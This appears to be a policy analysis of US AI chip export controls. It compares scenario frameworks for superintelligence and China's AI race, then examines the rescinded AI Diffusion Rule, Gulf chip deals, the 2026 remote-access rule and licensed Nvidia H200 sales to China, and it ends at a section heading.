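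The reason copying is easy also matters. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), Sullivan called easy catch-up "totally credible," citing Chinese labs that distill American models, and urged Washington to keep its chip controls. These positions are consistent as long as China catches up through distillation rather than by making good chips, because it still needs chips to run the distilled models. Once Chinese chips are good enough, the argument for controls mostly disappears.

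Sullivan and Feldman give direct advice on export controls only for the four worlds where China is racing. Their framework is therefore least helpful to officials who think China is not racing, and who might conclude that controls are unnecessary. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, and any chips China had already bought would help it.

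### From eight worlds to one policy

To turn the matrix into policy, officials first choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and check each major proposal against it. They then look for ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes in the worlds where the United States is most exposed, such as World One, even if they consider those worlds unlikely. Next they ask which policies work in several worlds, which ones they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case is wrong. The government keeps a plan ready for each world, and officials revise the odds and the policy as intelligence agencies report developments on the three questions.

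Suppose officials choose World Seven as their base case, where AI is bounded, copying is easy and China is racing. They would finance data centers abroad, license models widely and expect little from export controls. But because World One might arrive instead, and exports are harder to undo than a ban, they might keep the ban on sales to China and put some limits on resale by partners. Officials who started from World One would also ban sales to China, but they would restrict partners much more tightly. In this example, the choice of base case mainly changes the terms for other countries, because the risk of World One leads officials to ban sales to China either way.

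The procedure does not determine how much to hedge. Sullivan and Feldman want officials to think in probabilities, but they supply none and assign no payoffs to the outcomes. Officials would still need a decision rule to settle the amount.

The base case can also mislead. The most likely of eight worlds may have a probability of only 13%. Suppose officials give World Seven 20%, Worlds One, Two, Five and Six 15% each, Worlds Three and Four 7% each, and World Eight 6%. World Seven is the base case, and copying is easy there. But copying is hard in Worlds One, Two, Five and Six, which have a combined probability of 60%. Officials who relied on the base case would therefore assume that copying is easy when it is more likely to be hard, and this is the question that matters most for export controls. They could avoid this by asking, for each policy, which of the three questions it depends on and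 how likely each answer is.

Multiplying three separate estimates won't work, though, because the answers are linked. Segal warns that if AI can be used to develop AI, the gap between the leading powers and their followers may become too wide to close. Superintelligence would then tend to make catching up hard. Sullivan and Feldman say that China's decision to race will depend partly on how Beijing judges the other two questions. If the three answers were independent and each had a 50% chance, the probability of World One would be 12.5%. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of being possible, and the chances of hard catch-up and a Chinese race each rise to 80% when it is, the probability of World One is 32%.

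Even good evidence may not show which world we are in. In October 2026 Sullivan put the American lead over China at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). That could mean catching up is easy, because six months is short, or hard, because China remains behind despite years of effort. The framework has no threshold for choosing between these readings.

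Sullivan's own views show that the same planning procedure can support different export policies. *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a contest with China that "has no end date" and will take decades. Sullivan thinks China is running a different race from the United States, aiming to control production and critical inputs rather than lead in every frontier field. That seems closest to the worlds without superintelligence in which China is not racing, where the matrix includes no direct advice on export controls. He still wants tight controls on advanced chips, along with a large effort to spread American technology abroad. The controls make sense as a hedge against World One. But someone who wanted to sell China more chips could follow the same procedure from the same base case and hedge less against World One.

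### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025), Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, sorts people into three camps by what they expect from AI, instead of sorting possible futures. Sprinters expect human-level AI soon and think the first country to get it will keep an enduring, probably permanent advantage. Marathoners expect AI to spread sector by sector, so they think adoption matters more than a single breakthrough. Skeptics think human-level AI is decades away, if it comes at all, and worry about a bubble. Webster counts Narayanan and Kapoor among the skeptics, though their prediction of slow but profound change has much in common with the marathoners' view. None of the camps expects a superintelligence that others can easily copy.

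A government of sprinters would build data centers as fast as possible, hoard advanced chips and keep them from China. It might delay or cancel a new fighter or submarine to free up resources. If human-level AI failed to arrive, the government would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its industrial position. To hedge against this, Webster suggests sharing the cost with allies, loosening chip controls on the Middle East and encouraging data centers abroad. He admits that these steps could give Chinese companies access to the chips. That would weaken the sprinters' strategy, which depends on denying China those chips.

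Marathoners would put more effort into long-term partnerships, first with traditional allies and then with India and undecided states in the Middle East and Africa. They can hedge against overbuilding AI by investing in other technologies, such as quantum computing, and against a sudden sprint by laying the groundwork for a huge national data center campus. Skeptics can do little to hedge except watch what happens. They think allied chip controls could backfire, because they hope China will waste money on AI.

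Webster chooses the marathon "for now" because AI is already useful, human-level AI seemed unlikely in the near term, and a government running a marathon can increase or reduce its effort as events require. But this flexibility is useful only if the warning comes early enough. If power plants and data centers take three years to build and a sprint lasts one year, a government that starts building when the sprint begins will finish too late.

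The available time may be short. In a July 2026 interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a median date of the end of 2028 for AI taking over all AI research, little more than three years after Webster's article. But Sullivan and Feldman observe that many leading American labs are already betting on superintelligence. A government can follow a long-term strategy while its companies move quickly, which reduces the risk of falling behind in training models. This approach does less for security, since a company in a hurry may not protect its weights against a foreign intelligence service.

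### Preparing a late change of course

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, sees the uncertainty as a reason not to bet on victory. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (AI Prospects), he argues that this uncertainty will last because new methods can cut the computing power that a capability requires, automated research can take progress in unexpected directions, and neither side knows what the other has built or stolen. Chinese hackers, for example, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before they were discovered in 2023. Drexler concludes that no government can be confident of winning an AI arms race.

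He adds that gaining such confidence could be dangerous, because a nuclear power that became sure it was losing might take extreme measures. For example, it might explode a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere off its rival's coast, so that the electromagnetic pulse would destroy data centers hundreds of kilometers inland without directly killing anyone.

Drexler is more confident about the long run. He expects advanced AI to make it possible to write provably secure software, verify what weapons a rival has without exposing its secrets, and produce defensive systems on an enormous scale. In AI Prospects' *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he accepts that governments will keep competing in the near term, but wants them to plan for a late switch to cooperation before a crisis forces them to act. Meanwhile, rivals can work together on verification methods and safety standards at little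 risk to either side.

Timing is a weak point in this argument. Drexler himself expects the mass deployment of defenses to come last, because it requires secure software, verification and large manufacturing capacity. One state could acquire a decisive offensive weapon before then. Uncertainty may also make governments compete harder, since a state that cannot tell whether it is behind has reason to assume it is. Drexler acknowledges that a hedge that seems reasonable to one side can look like aggression to the other.

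His argument weakens the case for relying on chip denial, because more efficient methods let a rival do more with fewer chips. It is compatible with keeping export controls, and he thinks reversing current policies would be unrealistic. But it gives governments a reason to be more cautious with the controls, which can damage relations with a rival whose cooperation they may need later.

### Plans A to D

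The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, worries most about superintelligent AI that nobody can control, or that a few people use to seize power. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, explains the four plans it uses to think about strategy:

- **Plan A:** The United States and China agree to slow down, and each can verify that the other is complying.
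- **Plan B:** Without a strong agreement, the US government builds a lead of at least a year, sabotaging Chinese projects if necessary, and spends that lead on making AI safe.
- **Plan C:** Companies lead, with limited government involvement. Those in front have some concern about safety and gather computing power to gain time for it.
- **Plan D:** Companies race to superintelligence, and the leading company is not worried about safety.

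Marsh prefers Plan A, followed by Plan B, but considers Plan C or D most likely and Plan A least likely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* develops Plan A into a detailed scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would still carry a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe.

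Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the plan rests on four principles: buying time, publishing AI research, spreading AI widely and keeping progress reversible. Reversibility matters because the world's stock of chips would keep growing during a slowdown. If the deal collapsed, a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. So if the deal breaks down, he wants the two countries to be able to destroy the data centers built after it was made.

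Export controls have an uncertain place in these plans. Marsh thinks they probably help under Plan B if superintelligence is near, because they deny China much computing power. But they encourage smuggling, which leaves chips in places inspectors don't know about and makes Plan A harder to verify. They also give China more reason to make its own chips. Marsh is more hopeful about controls on chipmaking machines, especially if the United States relaxes limits on chips whose location it can verify.

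Chip controls also affect whether the two countries want a deal. Suppose a deal is worth 60 points to each side, while racing is worth 50 to the United States and 70 to China, so China refuses. If controls change the value of racing to 55 for the United States and 50 for China, both sides prefer the deal. But if tighter controls change it to 65 and 40, the United States refuses. These invented numbers show why Marsh can't say whether a larger American lead would make an agreement more likely.

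Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. The ease of copying American advances therefore strengthens the case for American restraint, at least while China remains a follower, even though it weakens the case for denying China chips.

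Plan A is a much poorer hedge against the possibility that superintelligence is not coming. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that people who doubt it is coming soon should oppose the plan. His argument holds for much of the plan's burden, because American companies would have to publish their research and accept audits of their data centers whether or not superintelligence is coming. But a ban on runaway AI research would do little harm if runaway research turned out to be impossible.

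### What the hedge must protect

Suppose tighter chip controls would add six months to the United States' lead but also push more chips into the black market and annoy its partners in the Gulf. Sullivan and Feldman would count the six months as a gain in most futures where catching up is hard, because they want the United States to keep its advantages whichever future arrives. Webster's marathoners would worry more about the Gulf partners, who would be hard to win back.

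Drexler thinks the longer lead could be a problem if it convinced Beijing that China was about to lose. Marsh would value the six months only if the United States used them to improve safety or reach an agreement, and he would worry about the smuggled chips because inspectors could no longer count them.

Sullivan and Feldman also differ from Kokotajlo on what diffusion should achieve. Sullivan and Feldman want other countries to use American systems, partly to keep them from using Chinese ones. Kokotajlo wants to prevent any company or country, including an American company or the United States itself, from holding a monopoly, and would let others catch up to the frontier. An American data center in the Gulf that Washington could switch off would serve Sullivan and Feldman's goal well but do much less for Kokotajlo's, because the United States would keep control.

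## Sharing chips with partners under limits

The United States has once adopted worldwide rules for conditional access, but it never put them into practice. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was meant both to keep advanced chips from China and to spread them almost everywhere else.

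### Three tiers of countries

BIS (2025) sorted the world into three tiers. The top tier had 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany. Their companies could import chips for use in those countries without a license, once they had certified that they would not pass the chips on. The bottom tier had China and the other states under an American arms embargo. BIS would normally refuse licenses to them and to their companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The middle tier had everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counted about 150 countries in this tier.

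BIS set the middle tier's limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training large models when BIS wrote the rule, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing a limit by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s.

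| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | In H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, if the government gives security assurances | up to 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per company and country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
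| Approved national operator, per company and country, 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP | 320,000 |

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) also put the basic country cap at about 50,000 chips, but it named the older A100 as the chip. The cap would have allowed about 158,000 A100s. The article compared the cap with a data center that Elon Musk's xAI had just finished, which had 100,000 chips, twice a middle-tier country's basic allowance for three years.

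But the cap covered only ordinary licenses. Chips in the data centers of approved operators did not count toward it, and BIS intended most large projects to go through those operators.

An operator could apply for one of two kinds of approval. National approval was open to companies from the top or middle tier and covered one country at a time. Universal approval was open only to companies from the United States and the 18 allies, and let them build in most of the world without a license for each shipment. In return, a company could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

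An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could put up to 250,000 of them in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia. It would therefore need at least four countries to use its full allowance. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. Three such companies could together put 210,000 chips in Malaysia, four times the country's basic cap.

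Approved operators had to guard their sites around the clock, screen staff for ties to Chinese intelligence, report every chip twice a year and have a procedure to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. A national operator also had to explain how it would prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

### The control on model weights

BIS also controlled the export of model weights for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would normally refuse to license them for users based outside the top tier. Companies from the top tier could store such weights in other countries if the data center met the security terms. An approved operator could not train such a model in a middle-tier country, but it could fine-tune one there using up to a quarter of the original computing. Customers could still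 use the models over a network, so a bank in Warsaw could have used the best American model without holding a copy.

BIS exempted published model weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. These exemptions kept BIS from restricting capabilities that anyone could already get by downloading an open model. But because open-weight models were only months behind by 2026, the control would have covered little more than the newest closed models.

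### What the rule offered in each world

In a superweapon world, the location limits would have mattered more than the country caps, because they would have kept most of the computing power of American and allied companies, and nearly all frontier training, in countries the US government trusted. Under the caps, a middle-tier country could still have used its basic allowance of 50,000 H100s to train a model at the threshold for weight controls, 10²⁶ operations. If the country put them all in one place and ran them at 40% of their top speed, they would do about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in about 58 days. The country would have struggled to keep up with the frontier after that.

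The rule partly suited a world in which AI is a general-purpose technology, because it gave allies easy access and left the middle tier free to rent AI services. Small orders needed no license, which would have covered most universities and ordinary companies. But the rule made too little allowance for growth. BIS had fixed the country caps through 2027, although nobody knew how much computing an AI-heavy economy would need, and had given India, with 1.4 billion people, the same basic cap as Malta. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* warned that the caps and ratios defied market logic in some cases and could become obsolete.

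### Objections and withdrawal

Brookings argued that the limits would reduce demand for American chips and encourage other countries to build computing systems without them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted that BIS exempted published models from its control on model weights, which gave middle-tier countries a reason to turn to open-source AI, where China was already the most prolific contributor. The rule might therefore have helped build a Chinese-led alternative, although it was meant to secure the American lead.

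The tiers also divided US partners from one another. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and Rhodium Group noted that this split the EU's internal market. A German company could buy chips freely for Frankfurt but not for Warsaw. *Computational Resource Control*, a paper from the Indian defense institute IDSA, describes how a middle-tier country could bargain for a higher cap by aligning its security and export controls with those of the United States.

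CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, endorsed the rule's aims but conceded that its complexity worried partners. It warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling.

The pause lasted 18 months. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce it, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive." The announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department did not repeal the rule, but it promised a replacement. In February 2026 BIS sent a new rule to the White House for review, and Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026)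 quoted earlier plans for a "more streamlined" framework.

In May 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. Companies were also unsure which older controls still applied. At the end of that month BIS had to confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licenses, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, including the weight control, the country caps and the approval scheme's geographic limits.

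### Whether the hedge failed on its merits

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in its last week, and the rule failed for lack of support because the next administration had no stake in it. BIS never enforced it, so there is no evidence of how many chips would have leaked or how many customers would have left.

But the rule's design was partly to blame for the lack of support. Conditional access works only if partners accept the conditions, and this rule imposed the same conditions on countries with very different needs and records. BIS could have set each country's cap according to its demand or smuggling record, and put all of the EU in one tier. The case for fixed worldwide caps was weak even in theory, but there was a much stronger case for approved operators and location limits, which let large projects go ahead and kept most computing power in trusted countries.

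The problem that the rule addressed remained after the rule was gone. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) had told clients that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) said that controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023 had already pushed smuggling toward Southeast Asia, and that controls there might push it on to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. It suggested that officials who tired of chasing smugglers might return to something like the tiers.

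In the meantime, Washington's policy was close to the leaky compromise that does worse than a coin toss, with many of the hedge's drawbacks and little of its protection. Partners had learned that the United States was willing to ration their computing power, while chips could go to countries such as Malaysia without the licenses that the rule would have required.

### Agreements in the Gulf

The administration turned from worldwide limits to deals with individual countries. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE promised to align its rules against diversion with American ones and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own. Press reports at the time described a plan to supply up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year,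 about a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under Biden-era licenses, and in September 2025 it obtained licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more.

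On the TPP scale, a Blackwell chip counts for more than two H100s, so G42's authorization alone exceeded the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole UAE. But as an approved national operator, G42 could have obtained about as much computing power under the rule by early 2026. The UAE negotiated roughly what the rule would have offered it and gave similar assurances in return.

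Once chips are running in Abu Dhabi, the United States has no practical way to take them back. It can still stop later shipments, withhold support and penalize a company that breaks its terms, but its leverage shrinks as deliveries proceed. If a partner expects 500,000 chips in all, a cutoff after 100,000 would deny it four-fifths of them, while a cutoff after 450,000 would deny it only a tenth. New generations of chips restore some of this leverage, because the partner will want those too.

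This kind of leverage works better if AI is a general-purpose technology, because a partner will then care about supplies for decades. It is less reliable if AI is a superweapon. If AI research sped up sharply, a government might need only the chips it already had, and the threat of withholding next year's chips would mean little. In that case, having an American company operate the data center is a stronger safeguard. The company can cut off a customer within minutes and has to obey American courts, unless the host government seizes the building first.

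### Export packages and a coalition

The American AI Exports Program is closer to pure diffusion. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to help groups of companies sell complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications abroad. The government offers the groups it chooses help with diplomacy and financing, including loans and guarantees. In October the Commerce Department began the program by asking companies how it should work.

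Kennedy (2026) gives the reasoning behind such a program in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*. He argues that long-term advantage goes to the most widely adopted system, and that many emerging markets lack both access to AI and the preparation to use it. A complete package could help them prepare, while a shipment of chips alone would not. The program does not replace export controls, since exporters still need a license wherever the law requires one. The program's leverage over buyers comes from contracts. A lender can delay the next payment and a software company can end a subscription, but a buyer that owns the hardware outright can run open models without either.

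The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition to secure the supply chain from minerals to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among its first signatories. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. Signatories promise to cooperate on investment and on protecting sensitive technology, but the declaration is not binding, does not guarantee anyone a supply of chips, and has no terms that apply to chips already installed.

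Membership does not guarantee lighter treatment either. Eleven months after Singapore signed, BIS put it on a list of countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

### Diffusion through American companies

That list is in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule restores earlier license requirements for other groups of countries, including the group with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The rule also limits how much computing power data centers anywhere may rent to companies headquartered in China.

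Carnegie had expected smuggling to move elsewhere and controls to follow, and Brazil's inclusion on the list fits that forecast. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions $12 billion in reported deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed was building a large data center in Malaysia.

Exporters can ship chips to the five countries without a license if they report the shipments and the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore keep building in Johor or Bangkok while their local competitors apply for licenses.

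Like the Diffusion Rule, the exclusion favors trusted operators. An American company no longer has to keep its computing power in any one of these countries below 7% of its total, but companies from Japan or Germany, which could have applied for universal approval under the old rule, now need a license to build in Singapore.

This is a sensible hedge for the United States. If AI is a general-purpose technology, Thai companies can still adopt it through American clouds, and if it becomes a superweapon, American companies will control most of the large clusters in the region. The danger is that, without a location limit, a lot of computing power could be concentrated in a country that BIS considers risky, where a hostile government could seize it.

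In The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), a source in the Thai technology industry said local data centers would have to find out who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the computing and whether the customer passes it on. They would need to pay for verification systems and specialist staff, and might have to leave capacity idle if they turned customers away. The source expected some customers to move to American clouds with a more certain supply of new chips, and projects that depend on Chinese technology companies as customers to be delayed.

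### What partners can do about the conditions

Singapore's government reacted cautiously to the rule. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports a joint statement in which two ministries said they were studying the details. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end a boom in data center construction across the region.

Besides the paperwork, partners object to depending on decisions made in Washington. A country whose hospitals and tax office run on an American cloud is exposed to those decisions, which have changed repeatedly. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Malaysia went from a planned cap, to no cap, to a license requirement. It also can't be sure whom to lobby, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the latest rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote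 access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another body write a BIS rule. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system, so a government could be penalized for what private companies do on its territory.

The obvious alternative is to buy Chinese chips, which the United States has tried to prevent. When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The supply of good Chinese chips is also limited. Even so, The Nation Thailand's source expected Chinese cloud companies in Thailand to use Chinese chips if they could no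 longer expand with American ones.

An example with invented numbers shows when a partner might switch from American to Chinese computing. Suppose American computing is worth 100 points a year to a country if supply continues, but an interruption would leave the country 100 points worse off than having no AI. If the chance of an interruption is q, the expected value of the American option is 100 − 200q. A weaker but dependable Chinese system worth 60 points becomes the better choice once q exceeds 20%. If Chinese chips improve until that system is worth 80, the threshold falls to 10%.

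The United States could keep a partner by offering better chips or by making a cutoff less likely. It could promise not to change the terms for several years, or to cut off only the operator that broke the terms. Such promises would leave it less free to react if a superweapon suddenly looked close. It could keep some of that freedom by reserving the right to stop large training runs while guaranteeing the computing that hospitals and banks use every day.

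A partner can also hedge by renting from an American cloud for its most demanding work and running open models on its own hardware for services it can't do without. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed this, since a buyer could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license. In the five listed countries, a local buyer now has to apply for one.

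## Selling a rival older chips

The United States has also tried a middle course with China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS put the policy into effect in January 2026 and began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

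### What a license requires

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* covers the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Tang and Tran (2026) describe most of the conditions below in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. The source for the performance ceiling is a legal summary on JD Supra.

| Subject | Condition |
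|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 |
| Volume | Total shipments to China no more than 50% of shipments of the equivalent product to US users |
| American supply | No material delay to US orders and no diversion of chip factory capacity from US customers |
| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before export |
| Government's share | 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States |
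| Use | The seller identifies users, including remote ones, restricts resale and prevents unauthorized remote access |

The tariff and the testing are possible because Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS still presumes that it will refuse to license shipments to China from outside the United States, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains.

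The licenses also govern how buyers use the chips, but American officials have little means of checking. A buyer could pass chips to a military laboratory through a shell company, and Nvidia's software that reports a chip's country appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips. The United States can reliably enforce only limits that apply before export, mainly those on the chips' performance and number.

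The performance limit excludes Blackwell chips, which have more than twice the H200's TPP of about 15,800. But the H200 is a large improvement for Chinese buyers. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20, a weakened chip that was previously the best China could legally buy. Tang and Tran also rate the H200 above Huawei's Ascend chips for software maturity, networking in large clusters and performance per watt, though the gap narrows when engineers closely tune Chinese hardware and software to each other.

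A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and networking, so the volume limit matters too. BIS tied the limit to American purchases of the same product, which have no particular connection to how much computing power would be dangerous for China to have. Some researchers estimate that the policy would let China buy just under 1 million H200s.

### What has reached China

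Far fewer chips have arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deccan Chronicle reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

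Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company may buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Ten full allowances would total 1 million chips, close to the researchers' estimate.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

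About 600,000 H200s may be waiting in Hong Kong for China's import approval, according to two unnamed sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would come to only $4,000 per chip. An H200 server with eight chips cost about 2 million yuan on China's unofficial market in late 2025, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy roughly 60,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the sources' figure is too high.

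### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued hardest for the sales. In late 2025 he estimated that China could be worth about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of an earnings call. He later called conceding that market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Revenue from old chips can help pay for developing new ones, and the Treasury gets a share.

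The strategic argument depends largely on software. Engineers who train models on Nvidia chips write code for Nvidia's programming tools, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of it. If Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei loses sales and the users who would find faults in its software. China then has less reason to build substitutes, and the United States can threaten to cut off supplies in a crisis. Kessler made a broader version of this argument when BIS announced the rule, predicting that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

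The money has been modest so far. Sales of $2.4 billion are about 2% of the $108 billion in revenue Nvidia had forecast for the whole quarter. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government collected about $600 million.

### Beijing's limits on purchases

Tang and Tran concluded in February 2026 that the sales did not appear to be changing China's push to make its own chips. But BIS had issued the rule only a month earlier, so they could not have measured the effect of large sales. Beijing's actions are better evidence against the dependence argument.

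By January 13, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to avoid foreign chips unless they were strictly necessary. In some cases they approved imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips in a "70:30" ratio. If that means seven Chinese chips for every three foreign ones, a company that wanted 30,000 H200s would have to order 70,000 Chinese chips, so American sales would bring customers to Huawei.

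In July Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000, for training models. Beijing wanted them to favor Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models. China thus gets American chips for training, where they are especially useful, while its own chipmakers keep the inference market, which grows as more people use AI. The United States gets little of the lasting Chinese reliance on American chips that was supposed to justify the risk of selling them.

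The dependence argument would be weak even without these limits, because an H200 replaces a Huawei sale only if the customer could have bought a Huawei chip instead. By the end of October, the unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. In a shortage that severe, Chinese chipmakers can probably sell everything they make, so imports mostly add to China's total supply.

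ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, which is good evidence that Chinese companies still rely on Nvidia. But the cards are less powerful than the H200 and already comply with American export rules, so the United States may be able to keep Chinese customers on Nvidia's software without selling them H200s.

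### Chips that cannot be recalled

Critics of the sales object that the chips help China immediately, while dependence would take years to build. The estimated 1 million H200s are more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Adding these imports to domestic production could therefore have more than tripled China's new supply.

That estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that Chinese companies would use the whole allowance and that Beijing would let them. Without H200s, some buyers would have rented computing power or smuggled in chips, so the net gain would be smaller than the computing power of the H200s sold.

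The rough formula for the American lead, ln R / ln g, implies that the lead shrinks by ln m / ln g years if chip sales multiply the rival's computing power by m. Here g is the yearly improvement in algorithms. If g is 4 or 5, a 10% increase in China's computing power would shorten the lead by about three weeks. Doubling China's computing power would shorten it by five or six months, most of Epoch AI's seven-month average gap. Deliveries of around 60,000 chips are probably closer to the 10% case, since they are a small fraction of the estimated ceiling.

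Looking only at the national total would understate the effect of concentrating the chips in one company. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H200s would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. A company with its full allowance of 100,000 H200s in one place could do it in 29 days.

The United States cannot take back a chip that has reached China, even if it revokes the export license. Nvidia says its location software, which only some models support, cannot switch a chip off. An old chip's share of the world's computing power falls as newer ones arrive, but better algorithms let it do more, perhaps four or five times as much after a year.

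The chips in Hong Kong are a partial exception. Nvidia might be able to withhold them if it still owns most of them. Once Chinese companies own them, Beijing can let them in at any time, regardless of Nvidia's decision to stop shipping.

### How the sales fare in each world

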